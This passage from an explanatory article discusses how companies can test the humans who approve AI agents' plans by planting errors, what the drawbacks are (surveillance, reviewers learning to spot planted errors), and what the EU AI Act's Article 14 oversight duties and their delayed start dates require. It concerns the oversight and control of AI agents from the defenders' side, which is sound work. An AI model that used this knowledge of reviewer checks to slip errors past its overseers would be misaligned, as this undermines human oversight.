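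A company could also plant errors in the plans employees review during everyday work, and give people who miss one a break or more training. The software would have to keep each altered plan from running after approval, reveal the error, and ask the employee to review the real plan. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Once people know the score counts, they may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones. The planted errors should therefore come from mistakes the agent has made, and employees should know the tests exist.

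### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They should also stay alert to automation bias. An approve button alone wouldn't meet that description, because it doesn't help the user interpret the plan or let them reverse what follows.

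These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27. According to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry, the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028.

The category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so it would probably include an agent that ranks applicants and emails the rejections but not the shop's refund agent, even if their checklists looked much the same. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance rules describe what overseers must do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A company that expects to come under Article 14 could use a planted-error test before the deadline to find out whether its own overseers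 can.
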